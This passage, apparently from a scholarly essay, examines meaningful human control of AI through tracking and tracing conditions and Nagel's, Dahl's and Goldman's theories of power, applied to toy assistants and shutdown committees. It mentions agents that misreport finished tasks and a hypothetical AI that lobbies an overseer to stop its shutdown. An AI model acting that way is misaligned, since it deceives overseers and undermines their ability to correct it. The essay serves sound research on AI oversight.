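Requiring normative reasons therefore excludes some manipulation, but it weakens the connection to what people want. A machine could satisfy the tracking condition by always doing what the balance of reasons required, even if that meant overruling everyone in charge of it. Like a shutdown-aligned system, it could act well without waiting for instructions. Only the tracing condition would then connect its behaviour to a particular person.

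### If a reason belongs to everyone

Veluwenkamp's interpretation creates a further problem for saying who is in control. Some reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning that they depend on who has them. If a patient is my mother, I have a reason to visit her that a stranger doesn't have. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*. If a visit matters only because of the happiness it would produce, anyone who could produce the same happiness has the same reason to visit. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

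Supporters of the tracking condition expect it to help identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. But if the danger of hitting a pedestrian is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator, an automated car's response to that danger can't show which of them controls the car. So if all normative reasons are agent-neutral in this way, tracking them never shows who is in control. Motivating reasons avoid this problem because they are beliefs and desires, which always belong to someone.

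Veluwenkamp describes three possible replies. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories of personal responsibility. The third reply, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to use tracking only to establish that the system responds to the right reasons, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

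*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply, based on people's roles. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. Perhaps everyone has some reason to respect confidentiality, but her position gives her a particular duty to protect her group's unpublished work. A system that responds to these reasons is responding to *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply covers only systems whose principal has an identifiable role.

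Their reply doesn't help when two people share the role. If two supervisors have the same duty to the same students, a system's response to that duty can't show which supervisor controls it. Baum and colleagues leave cases with several principals for later work. Even with one supervisor, the system might protect students' meetings only because its manufacturer programmed it to. It would then respond to a reason she has, but not because she has it. A tester could check this by changing her role and seeing whether the system's behaviour changed.

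### Attempts to apply the condition

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn tracking and tracing into guidance for designers. They propose four properties for a system made up of people and AI:

1. It has an explicitly defined domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
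3. A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The 13 researchers came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed ways to achieve tracking and tracing, then grouped their ideas into these properties, so the properties are design proposals, not experimental findings. The first property extends the car industry's "operational design domain", which specifies the conditions in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where a system *ought* to work. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but its morally acceptable use is to drive in nails.

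They illustrate the properties with automated cars and with a hiring system that scores job applicants' video interviews. The hiring system learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer wants a more diverse workforce and chooses the pass mark, but gets no explanation of the scores. Changing the pass mark changes who passes, so the system responds to that decision. But if it gives higher scores to people who resemble current employees, no pass mark will make it respond to the employer's reasons for wanting diversity.

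*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, applies the tracking condition to partially automated driving. It treats the condition as satisfied when the car's behaviour fits people's reasons at four levels: moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). For example, if a driver has a reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way the driver considers smooth.

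However, a car can fit a driver's reasons without tracking them. A driver may happen to like the only way the car ever changes lanes, just as the reporting assistant that always sends is usually right. Researchers could test for tracking by checking whether the car behaves differently for drivers who prefer different styles, or adapts when one driver's preference changes.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses an experiment to compare two established ways of sharing control between a driver and an automated system. It combines measures of behaviour with questionnaires and qualitative evidence to examine how far each arrangement lets drivers experience meaningful control, and which objective measures are associated with that experience. This combination is useful because a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to fail to detect a lorry.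 Evidence about what drivers notice also matters for tracing, since drivers can't reasonably be responsible for supervising a car if they can't tell when it needs their help.

### Agents that act ahead of instructions

An AI agent that plans and carries out long tasks may take many actions that nobody specifically instructed it to take. Baum and colleagues describe a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Requiring the head to approve every action would defeat the purpose of the agent, but if she reviews only the overall pattern of its actions afterwards, she may discover a problem too late.

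For instance, the agent might decline meetings that conflict with existing commitments. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away over a week are students. Each refusal looks reasonable, but the pattern goes against the principal's commitment to mentoring. The agent has responded to proximal reasons but missed a distal one.

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. After the agent acts, the principal inspects what it did and revises the agenda, and she repeats this for as long as she uses the agent.

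The agenda has to express reasons as well as fixed rules, because a new fact can change what a reason supports. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a journalist who turns out to be a long-standing collaborator.

This proposal gives a tester something definite to vary. The tester could add mentoring to the agenda and see whether the agent accepts more meetings with students. But if the principal never thought to include it, the agent could track the agenda perfectly and still neglect mentoring. Baum and colleagues call this a specification failure. They distinguish it from failing to put the agenda into a form the agent can use, failing to make the agent comply, and failing to inspect the results.

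Under their account, the principal must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. She owes the people affected an explanation but does not necessarily deserve blame. If the technology failed to carry out a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer for that. Making someone answerable doesn't by itself give the principal control over what the agent does.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and regular inspections could create an illusion of control. Their account is philosophical and doesn't test an agent of this kind. They also cite a study in which deployed agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't completed, which would make such agents' reports unreliable for inspection. Baum and colleagues argue that developers should delay deployment if they can't yet meet the technical requirements for a high-risk use.

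### What a formal version would need

A formal tracking condition could use the interventions that define response incentives. Let R stand for the facts that count as reasons, Z for features that should make no difference, and G(r) for the set of acceptable actions when the reasons are r. A system with action A would track the reasons if

P(A ∈ G(r) | do(R = r, Z = z)) ≥ 1 − δ

for all r and z in a specified range. Here δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The domain proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could supply the range. Their comparison of tracking with a thermometer explains why the formula needs Z: the mercury should move when the temperature changes, but not when only the humidity does. For the reporting assistant, R is whether the contents are private and Z is the colour of the header.

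Someone still has to decide which actions belong in G(r). Reasons interact, so they have to consider combinations of reasons as well as each reason separately. Ten yes-or-no reasons have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. There may also be several acceptable actions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that both tracking and tracing have a problem when reasons do not settle the choice. In such a case, a system could satisfy the formula by tossing a coin, but no human reason would explain why it chose one acceptable action over another.

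The dispute about motivating and normative reasons affects what a tester can vary. If R describes people's states of mind, the tester can change one person's aims while keeping everyone else's fixed, to find out whose aims the system follows. If R describes facts, the tester can add medical details to a report, but can't change whether privacy matters. If the reasons are agent-neutral, R and G(r) are the same for the driver and the designer, so the system tracks one person's reasons exactly when it tracks the other's.

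A response incentive requires only that optimal policies respond to a variable in some way, whereas the tracking formula applies to the system's actual policy and requires acceptable actions throughout the range. The two can also favour opposite behaviour, as when the university's grade predictor has an incentive to respond to race but tracking favours ignoring it.

Even an incentive to respond to the right reason doesn't guarantee tracking. Suppose the reporting assistant earns 1 for each report it sends but loses 2 if that report is private, so it does best by holding private reports. It can see only the header, which is red on all private reports and no others. Every optimal policy holds reports with red headers. Privacy has a response incentive, because changing the contents would normally change the header. But if a tester put private material under a plain header, the assistant would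 send it.

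## Nagel's account of power: preferences as causes of outcomes

The tracking condition concerns the reasons for and against an action, while Jack Nagel's account of power concerns what people want. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), he defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between someone's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. By this definition, people can have power without giving an order. Earlier definitions compared what happens when someone acts with what happens when they don't, so they missed cases where others do what a person wants without being told.

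### What Dahl's definition leaves out

The best known of those definitions, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on an American street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply. A police officer who makes them turn at a junction where most traffic goes straight on does have power over them.

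The amount of power is the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, whether or not his teacher suggests it, but a 99% chance if the teacher threatens to fail him. The suggestion has an M of 0 and the threat an M of 0.98. M can also be negative, as when asking a son to mow the lawn makes him go swimming instead. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that someone who expects this reaction can still get their way by asking for the opposite. The principal of the contrary assistant could do the same.

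Dahl adds two necessary conditions: A must act before B responds, and there must be some connection between them. The order of events can show who is really in charge. If a company's top officials comply with every policy its president announces, but the head of sales suggested each one to the president first, the president may have less power than it seems.

Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through the manipulation of information and through what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called "anticipated reactions". People often do what someone wants because they expect a bad reaction if they don't. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the example of farm policy. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies would react to any reform and may avoid proposing one they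 would fight. The lobbies then have little to do, so someone who looked only at their actions could conclude that they had little influence.

### Replacing actions with preferences

Nagel first suggested modifying John Harsanyi's version of Dahl's measure, which added the costs of using power. Nagel's 1975 definition instead replaces the action with a preference. Dür quotes it to explain that influence generally means being able to bring a decision into line with what one wants. For example, what farmers want affects what the Commission expects them to do, which affects what it proposes. If the Commission would have proposed something else had the farmers wanted it, they have power even if they never write a letter.

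Starting from preferences also excludes effects that people cause but don't want. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes a man who takes out his wallet to give to charity and gets robbed. His action helped cause the robbery, but the robbery was not an exercise of his power. Similarly, if a would-be leader orders people to march and they loudly refuse, she has changed their behaviour without getting what she wanted.

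Abizadeh proposes a "welcome test" with two versions. The backward-looking version is whether the person favoured what happened, and the forward-looking version is whether an outcome would occur if they favoured it. People with a reliable water supply pass the first version whenever they want water, but they fail the second because the pipes would still deliver water if they wanted kombucha.

Nagel's wording also avoids a problem with the word "can" in Dahl's definition. Parietti (2015) argues in *On the Concept of Power* that definitions that use "can" are circular, because "A can get B to act" already means that A has the power to do so. A definition in terms of causes is not circular in this way, at least for power that is affecting outcomes. For potential power, it still needs an account of what would happen if the person's preferences were different.

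### Measuring the relation

Replacing the action in Dahl's formula with a preference gives a measure of Nagel's relation. These writers discuss power among people, so applying their definitions to the reporting assistant is an extension of their work. For the assistant, the measure is

P(hold | do(wish = hold)) − P(hold | do(wish = send))

The next table compares this with the effect of changing only the instruction, which is closer to what Dahl had in mind. It uses the figures from the original example, in which the principal gives the wrong instruction on 10% of days.

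| Policy | Effect of the wish | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the instruction | 0.8 | 1 |
| Read the wish | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | −0.8 | −1 |

The assistant that reads its principal's wishes gives the principal the most power in Nagel's sense but no power through instructions. Max Harms designed his measure to give the opposite result, so that Queen Alice would have no power over servants who read her face and ignored her orders.

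Interventions matter because preferences can match outcomes without causing them. Dahl discovered this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes as evidence. A "chameleon" who guessed how the majority would vote, and then voted the same way, could come top of such a ranking without having any influence. For the wish-reading assistant's log, Dahl's formula similarly gives an M of about 0.32 for an instruction that has no effect.

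Political scientists can rarely change what a lobby wants, so they rely on indirect evidence. Dür describes three methods:

- *Process-tracing* follows the steps from a group's preferences to a decision. It can miss influence that leaves no record, such as lobbying behind closed doors.
- *Attributed influence* relies on surveys of the groups or of expert observers. It measures perceptions, which can differ widely. Campaign groups say that business dominates European trade policy, while business lobbyists complain that campaign groups have more power.
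- *Preference attainment* compares the outcome with what each group wanted. A group may look weak by this measure because it was fighting off something even worse.

Researchers could sometimes test an AI system better by changing what people want. They might toss a coin to decide whether to promise each volunteer a bonus if the assistant sends a report or a bonus if it holds the report. If the assistant doesn't know about the bonuses, any difference in its behaviour between the two groups shows how far that behaviour depends on the volunteers' unspoken preferences.

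### Can a preference cause anything without an action?

The political philosopher Brian Barry would call much of this luck. *Power and Luck* (2012) explains that he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as how much trying increases that probability. In his view, an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome. If trying means giving an instruction, the principal of the wish-reading assistant is perfectly lucky and not at all decisive, because they always get what they want whether or not they give instructions. The principal of the assistant that always sends is also merely lucky, with a 95% chance of getting what they want.

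But the two principals differ in a way that Barry's distinction obscures. If both wanted the report held, only the first would get their way. Abizadeh uses this kind of difference to argue for power without intentional action. In his example, a mafia godfather's men know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes without being told. They learn that a police officer is building a case against him and kill the officer before the godfather has heard about the case. They would try to bring about whatever he wanted. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, in contrast to the *agential* power that people exercise through intentional actions.

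One objection is that the godfather's power comes from actions, because his men fear revenge. Abizadeh replies that past violence may have created the godfather's reputation, but he isn't acting when he benefits from it. Abizadeh accepts that the godfather is exercising agential power if he has already decided to punish anyone who fails him. But the godfather may not have decided this, and he would have the same power if his men wrongly believed that he could take revenge.

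Abizadeh also varies the case to remove the fear of revenge. One godfather is only a figurehead, whose men serve him because they would fall with him if a rival gang won. Another is bedridden and harmless, but his men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine doing anything else. In both cases, the godfather's preferences still affect what his men do.

A preference must still be connected to the outcome in some way. The men may have observed the godfather for years, or learned his aims from other people. But he has no particular wish about the officer until he hears of him. A wish he doesn't yet have cannot cause the killing, so a causal account has to rely on something that already exists, such as his general aim of staying out of prison. The same question arises for an AI system that anticipates what its principal will want. The system may respond to the principal's existing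 aims and still get a particular case wrong, if those aims would lead the principal to want something other than what it does.

### Power without causation

Abizadeh goes further than Nagel and argues that power need not involve causation either. In his example, a government keeps corporate taxes low because it fears that hundreds of small businesses will move away if it raises them. One owner cannot move for family reasons, so the government need not worry about losing him, and his preferences have no effect on the tax rate. If all the businesses came to need better-educated workers, their owners would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools. The government would then raise taxes to stop the mobile owners from leaving, and the immobile owner would again get what he wanted. Abizadeh concludes that the immobile owner has power because the outcome varies systematically with his preferences.

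If the economy changes, his preferences change along with everyone else's, and the tax rate changes too. But if an intervention changes only his preferences, the tax rate stays the same. By Nagel's causal definition, the mobile owners therefore have power collectively, but he does not have it individually.

The causal definition seems better suited to questions about an individual's control of an AI system. Suppose a company regularly updates an assistant to suit most of its users. Someone with typical tastes will keep getting what they want, even as their tastes change along with most other users'. But if that person alone changes their mind, the assistant's behaviour will stay the same, because it responds to what its users want as a group.

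Several people can also share power without any of them being decisive. Abizadeh gives the example of three assassins who push a car over a cliff when any two would have been strong enough. The car would still have fallen if one of them had stayed at home, but each helped to cause its fall. Similarly, if a majority of three overseers can shut down an AI system and all three want to, changing one overseer's mind makes no difference. Testing only this case could therefore suggest that none of them has any power. But if each overseer is as likely as not to want a shutdown, independently of the others, each one's preference decides the outcome half the time, when the other two disagree with each other.

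### When someone else forms the preference

A person's preferences can cause an outcome even if someone else created those preferences, as the persuading assistant did. Nagel's relation then holds at more than one point in the causal chain. Suppose a company wants its users to share more reports, and its assistant persuades them to want this too. The company's preference causes the users' preference, which causes the outcome. The company therefore has power through its users, although they still have power in the limited sense that the assistant would hold a report if they wanted it held.

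The company's effect on the assistant's action depends on how much the company changes what the principal wants and how much that changes the action. Suppose the company's influence raises the chance that a principal wants a report sent from 50% to 90%, and the assistant follows instructions that match this wish 90% of the time. The assistant then sends the report 90% of the time when the principal wants it sent and 10% of the time otherwise, a difference of 80 percentage points. If the company has no other influence, it raises the chance that the report is sent by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

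Abizadeh notes that when someone has elicitory power, others can get what they want by shaping that person's preferences. A rival who could change the godfather's aims would not have to bribe his men. A wish-reading system is therefore a particularly direct route for manipulation, because changing what the principal wants affects the system's behaviour even if the principal never acts on the new preference.

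Preferences can also adapt to outcomes, which reverses the causal direction. Someone whose assistant always sends reports may gradually stop wanting any of them held back. They would become more satisfied but still have no power in Nagel's sense because, like the chameleon senator, they would agree with every result without affecting any.

### When the principal cannot countermand the system

Nagel's relation and obedience can each exist without the other. The wish-reading assistant gives its principal power even though it ignores instructions, and a shutdown-aligned system that infers wants accurately can do the same. Obedience requires an effective instruction, but the instruction need not come from the right person's wants. If a thief steals the principal's password, an obedient assistant will do what the thief wants.

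Power in Nagel's sense also depends on which outcome we consider. The principal of the wish-reading assistant has power over whether it sends the report, but not over whether it does as instructed. If the assistant reads wishes perfectly, the second kind of power seems unnecessary, because following instructions would change what it does only when the principal asks for something they don't want.

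That argument fails if the assistant's understanding of its principal can break down. Suppose that each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the assistant starts to misread the principal, after which it decides wrongly every day. If nobody can countermand or repair it, it will decide wrongly on about 370 of the first 1,000 days, on average. If the principal can notice the problem and have it fixed after five wrong days, the average falls to about five. Mistaken interventions on 0.5% of days would add about five more. In this example, the ability to countermand is well worth having, even though it makes the assistant's decisions slightly worse while its understanding is sound.

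Nagel's measure would reveal the breakdown if someone tested for it, because the assistant would stop responding correctly to the principal's wishes. But the measure gives the principal no way to restore the relation, and wanting something more strongly may not help when the assistant misreads what they want.

People can also choose their instructions more easily than their wants. A principal can test whether an assistant follows instructions by telling it to hold a report, but cannot decide to want the report held for the sake of a test. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines power as the extent to which agents can voluntarily determine an outcome. By that standard, a principal whose only influence is through involuntary wants has little or no power, however well the system serves them.

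Having to give an instruction also gives people a chance to decide. The godfather might have wanted the officer dead but been unwilling to order the killing. Abizadeh treats preferences as all-things-considered judgements, so the men should take account of any doubts the godfather has. But he may not have worked out what he thinks, because nobody has asked him.

Nagel's relation is therefore not enough for control if control includes being able to correct a system that misunderstands its principal. The ability to countermand the system can matter even if the principal never uses it. Abizadeh describes an assassin who watches a rival and will shoot the victim only if the rival fails. Abizadeh argues that this assassin exercises agential power by holding his fire, because he does so intentionally and stands ready to act. Similarly, a principal who watches a wish-reading assistant, intending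 to stop it if it goes wrong, makes a decision each time they let it continue, which they could not do without a way to stop it.

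## Goldman's account of power: what would happen if a person wanted otherwise

A principal who could stop a system but lets it run gets the same result as one who is happy for it to run and could not have stopped it. The two differ only in what would have happened had they wanted something else. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, built a general account of power on this difference. He hoped it would help people study how far an elite dominates a country, and how equality of power relates to justice. On his analysis, a person has power over an issue when two things are true:

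1. If they wanted it to go one way, it would.
2. If they wanted it to go the other way, it would do that instead.

Either half is too easy to satisfy alone. The assistant that always sends the report satisfies the first half for a principal who wants it sent, but fails the second. Abizadeh discusses an example, originally from Goldman, of a farmer with a machine that can produce rain on a dry day but cannot prevent it on a wet one. On a day that would otherwise be dry, the farmer gets rain if she wants it and sunshine if she doesn't, so she has power over whether it rains. On a wet day it rains whatever she wants, so she has no power over it.

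Abizadeh argues that if the farmer is ready to use her machine on a wet day, she still ensures that it rains, although she doesn't cause it. This fits Goldman's analysis, because ensuring one outcome requires only the first half of it, while power over the issue requires both halves. A stop button works like the rainmaking machine. On an ordinary day, the principal decides whether the system runs. During a power cut, the system is off whatever the principal wants, so the principal can be sure that it has stopped but has no power over whether it runs.

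Goldman's conditions concern what a person might want, so someone can have power over an outcome they would never choose. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe whose computer holds *Treasure Island* and a recording of a Wagner opera. He always reads because he dislikes Wagner, but his dislike doesn't make him unable to play the opera.

A harder case is a Robinson with a phobia so severe that he cannot want to hear Wagner. Braham would remove the opera from his list of options. Goldman's conditions, taken literally, would keep it there, because it may still be true that he would play the opera if he wanted to hear it. The same problem arises when an assistant has talked its principal out of ever wanting a report held.

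### Acts, knowledge and cost

Abizadeh lists Goldman among the writers who think power works only through what people do. On this view, a want has to lead to an act, and the act to the outcome. The assistant that reads wishes therefore gives its principal power in Nagel's sense but not in Goldman's, because the outcome doesn't depend on anything the principal does.

Because Goldman's conditions involve a person's acts, they also depend on what that person knows. The principal of the contrary assistant fails both conditions while they believe that it obeys, but meets both once a colleague tells them about the reversal, even though the assistant has not changed. A tester therefore could not tell whether the principal had power over the assistant by examining the assistant alone.

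Goldman also counts a person as having less power over an outcome the more they would have to sacrifice to bring it about. Suppose that holding a report would be worth between 0 and 10 units to the principal, with every value equally likely, and that the assistant always complies with a request to hold it.

| Cost of making the request | How often the principal makes it | Average gain after costs |
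|---|---|---|
| 0 (a keystroke) | 100% | 5 |
| 2 (a phone call) | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 (a drive to the data centre) | 20% | 0.2 |

Carey and Everitt's obedience condition gives the same result in every row, because it concerns what the system does when an intervention sets the request, and an intervention takes no effort from the principal. If holding the report counts as shutdown, their vigilance condition fails in the second and third rows, because the principal sometimes doesn't make a request that would be better for them if it took no effort. But vigilance is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't distinguish the phone call from the drive.

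### Getting what you want without power

Braham distinguishes power, the ability to force an outcome, from success, getting what one wants. A slave whose preferences perfectly match the master's always succeeds but may have no power. Goldman's second condition explains this, because the master would still prevail if the slave came to want something else.

Barry distinguishes luck, which is what people get without trying, from decisiveness, which is what trying adds. The distinction also applies to countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but *Power and Luck* points out that this doesn't make Mexico more powerful.

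The political scientist Keith Dowding developed Barry's idea. He defined a person's power as the probability that they would get what they want if they acted, across all possible situations that differ from the actual one only in what other people want. Unlike luck and decisiveness, power in this sense stays the same when other people change their minds. Dowding varies what everyone else wants, whereas Goldman varies what the person wants. Taken literally, Dowding's formula can assign power to someone who has none. On a yes-or-no question where others are equally likely to favour either side, someone whose vote nobody counts would get their way half the time and so score 1/2. Subtracting their probability of getting their way without acting, as Barry's measure of decisiveness does, reduces the score to zero.

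Dowding thinks that luck can be systematic. Owners of capital, for example, often get the policies they want without doing anything, because politicians worry about the economy and the next election. Their position in society makes them lucky, whether or not they are also powerful. He suggests that the powerful can be told apart from the merely lucky by their ability to respond when someone challenges their interests. He also warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from getting what they want.

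In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund object that this takes politics out of inequality. Owners of capital constrain governments by carrying on their business, since a government's chances of re-election depend on what those owners do with their money. When outcomes match one group's interests year after year, something must be sustaining the match, whereas a single lottery win may be luck. They also point to Scandinavia, where different political choices have produced a different distribution of income, so the advantages of capital are not inevitable.

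Goldman's conditions define this disagreement more precisely than the word "luck" does. If the government would raise taxes when business owners came to want that, because it needs their investment, the owners have more than luck, even if they never speak to a minister. If it would keep taxes low for its own reasons, they are only lucky on this issue. Whether the owners have acted so far doesn't settle which case applies.

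Lukes and Haglund are more persuasive about the people who lose out. Dowding attributes much of their weakness to the difficulty of organising a large group, which can exist without any opponent. Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful people often create that difficulty or make it worse. In the United States, weak legal protection makes it risky for workers to form a union, and in the American South racist attitudes kept striking white workers from joining black workers against the mining companies. Goldman's treatment of cost fits these cases well. A company that made it slow and expensive for users to object to its AI system would reduce their power over the system without overruling them.

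### Three overseers and a majority vote

If three overseers can stop an AI system by majority vote and all of them want it stopped, it will stop even if one of them changes their mind. Each overseer therefore fails Goldman's second condition, given what the others want. But the system would have run if all three had wanted it to, so they control it together.

Goldman solves this by applying the conditions to groups. A group has power over an issue if the outcome would go whichever way its members all wanted. Any two of the overseers form such a group, since they can outvote the third. An individual shares in a group's power if the group would lose that power without her. Each overseer is indispensable to two of the three possible pairs. An observer who attends the meetings without a vote could join any of these pairs, but she would have no share in its power, because the pair would keep that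 power without her.

How much power each overseer has depends on how often her vote matters, which is half the time if their wants are evenly and independently divided. From the first overseer's point of view, there are then four equally likely cases:

| Second overseer | Third overseer | Result if the first wants to stop | Result if the first wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stops | Stops |
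| Stop | Continue | Stops | Runs |
| Continue | Stop | Stops | Runs |
| Continue | Continue | Runs | Runs |

Her vote is decisive in the two middle rows, but she gets her way in three cases out of four, because the others sometimes give her what she wants anyway.

The figure of one half depends on the overseers disagreeing fairly often. If each of the other two wants to stop with probability p, the first is decisive with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99. The figure also depends on the other two voting independently. If they read the same briefing and always vote alike, the first is never decisive, even if they vote to stop exactly half the time.

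Braham describes the standard way to count such cases, the Banzhaf index. For each person, it takes all the coalitions that include them, and finds the share in which their departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. With n members, it is

swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

where a swing is a coalition that wins with the person and loses without them. An overseer in a committee of three belongs to four coalitions: herself alone, two pairs, and all three together. She has a swing in the two pairs, so her index is 2/4. Goldman himself used the framework of swings in 1974 to analyse a related index.

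The index equals the difference that one overseer's want makes to the chance of a shutdown if each of the others independently has a 50% chance of wanting one. The next table gives this difference for other voting rules.

| Rule for stopping the system | Chance it stops if she wants that | Chance it stops if she doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer can stop it | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
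| A majority must agree | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| All three must agree | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| A chief decides (for the chief) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| A chief decides (for the other two) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The first and third rules score the same, even though an overseer who sees a danger can always stop the system under the first rule and usually can't under the third. The index gives equal weight to the power to stop the system and the power to keep it running, while people who design shutdown procedures normally don't value the two equally.

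An equal share of power is not enough either. Goldman's *What Is Democracy (and What Is Its Raison D’Etre)?* (2015) defines a democratic system as one with substantial equality of political power, and holds that how much equality a system needs to be called democratic depends on the context. The first three rules in the table all give the overseers equal power, but each overseer's share is twice as large under majority rule as under the other two.

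With more than two options, it may be unclear what the group wants. Suppose three overseers can stop the system, retrain it or let it run. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers retraining, then running, then stopping, and the third prefers running, then stopping, then retraining. Different majorities then favour stopping over retraining, retraining over running, and running over stopping. Goldman's conditions still work when all the members agree, but here the group has no preference for the system to respond to.

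### Who caused the shutdown

Counting swings shows what might happen over many votes. After a unanimous vote, people may also want to know whether each overseer helped cause that particular shutdown. The two questions are closely linked. *Social Power and Social Causation* (Braham, 2008) describes a long line of writers, from Thomas Hobbes to Dahl and Nagel, who saw a strong similarity between having power and being a cause. On this view, having the power to bring something about means being able to cause it.

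Under the usual test of causation, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. When all three overseers vote to stop, no single vote passes this test, because the other two would have been enough. Abizadeh instead uses what lawyers and philosophers call the NESS test, which something passes if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of the conditions that were actually present. Any two votes to stop are sufficient, and each vote is necessary to two of the three pairs, so all three overseers pass. If the vote is two to one to stop, only one pair is sufficient, so its two members pass and the dissenter doesn't.

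Abizadeh concludes that each voter in a unanimous majority is a partial cause of the result and exercises power with the others without being decisive. He takes this to refute the view, which he attributes to Dahl and his followers, that people exercise power only when the result would have been different without them. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) uses the NESS test and game theory to derive a measure of how much each person contributed to an actual event.

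The NESS test needs an extra condition to exclude things that come too late. In one of Abizadeh's cases, an assassin shoots a sleeping victim at 3:00, unaware that a rival killed him at 2:30. Her shot was sufficient to kill him, so it passes the test, but it didn't cause his death. Similarly, if an overseer stops a system at 2:30 and a timer would have stopped it at 3:00, the overseer caused the shutdown, not the timer. She is responsible for the earlier stop, but the system would have been off by 3:00 whatever she wanted, so her power is limited to the half-hour before then.

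### Whether to count people's actual preferences

The Banzhaf index ignores what people are likely to want. Braham and his co-author Manfred Holler think this is right, but Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén think it can be a serious mistake.

One of their examples is a federal government that needs the consent of either one of two provinces to pass a law. The index gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4. But the government can offer one province almost nothing, and the province will accept, because otherwise the government will go to the other. Napel and Widgrén had concluded that the provinces are more or less powerless. Braham and Holler reply that either province could still refuse but would rather not. They argue that denying this ability confuses having a power with using it, like saying that salt isn't soluble until someone puts it in water.

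Napel and Widgrén (2005) respond in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that solubility comes in degrees, and that a measure of power has to show how much power someone has. They also doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between what people cannot do and what they will not do. David Hume wrote that he felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains.

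Napel and Widgrén mainly argue that what people want affects how others treat them, and therefore what they can achieve. For example, Muammar Gaddafi's oil money could buy more or less depending on what other governments thought he intended to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. Napel and Widgrén therefore measure power by how sensitive the outcome is to a person's behaviour. They give more weight to situations that are likely to arise when everyone acts strategically, and none to situations that cannot arise. Their framework can allow the other players to adapt when a person's preferences change, or treat the change as a surprise.

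That choice would greatly affect a test of the three overseers. Suppose that whenever the AI system learns that the first overseer wants to stop it, it persuades the second to vote for letting it run. The result then depends on the third, and the system stops half the time. If the first overseer wants it to run, it stops a quarter of the time, as before. Her power is the difference, 25 percentage points. If she changed her mind secretly and voted accordingly, the system could not lobby anyone, and her measured power would be 50 points.

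Braham and Holler's index seems the better guide for choosing a committee's rules before anyone knows who will sit on it, since the members' preferences are unknown and will change anyway. Napel and Widgrén are more convincing about a particular committee overseeing a system that can anticipate its members. They accept that preferences can be left out when one person's wants have virtually no effect on anyone else's behaviour, as in a general election. Goldman's conditions are compatible with both positions. The conditions set aside what a person actually wants, but they can include how others would react if she wanted something else.

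### The AI definitions by Goldman's standard

Goldman's two conditions require the outcome to match what the person wants, whichever outcome that is. A response incentive requires the system's behaviour to depend on what the person wants, but not to match it. Obedience requires a match in only one case, because it has no equivalent of Goldman's second condition, that the system would keep running if the principal wanted it to.

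Non-obstruction seems closest to Goldman's account because it varies the human's preferences and requests widely. But it compares the system with shutdown, whereas Goldman compares the outcome with what the person wants. A system that always shuts down therefore satisfies non-obstruction, even though nobody has power over whether it runs.

Two unhelpful systems show how these standards differ. The first row of the table tests whether the system's actual policy responds to an instruction, and non-obstruction covers changes that preserve vigilance.

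| Standard | Always shuts down | Does the opposite of each request |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the request | Fails | Passes |
| Obedience | Passes | Fails |
| Non-obstruction | Passes | Fails |
| Goldman's power over whether it runs | Fails | Passes only if the principal knows about the reversal |

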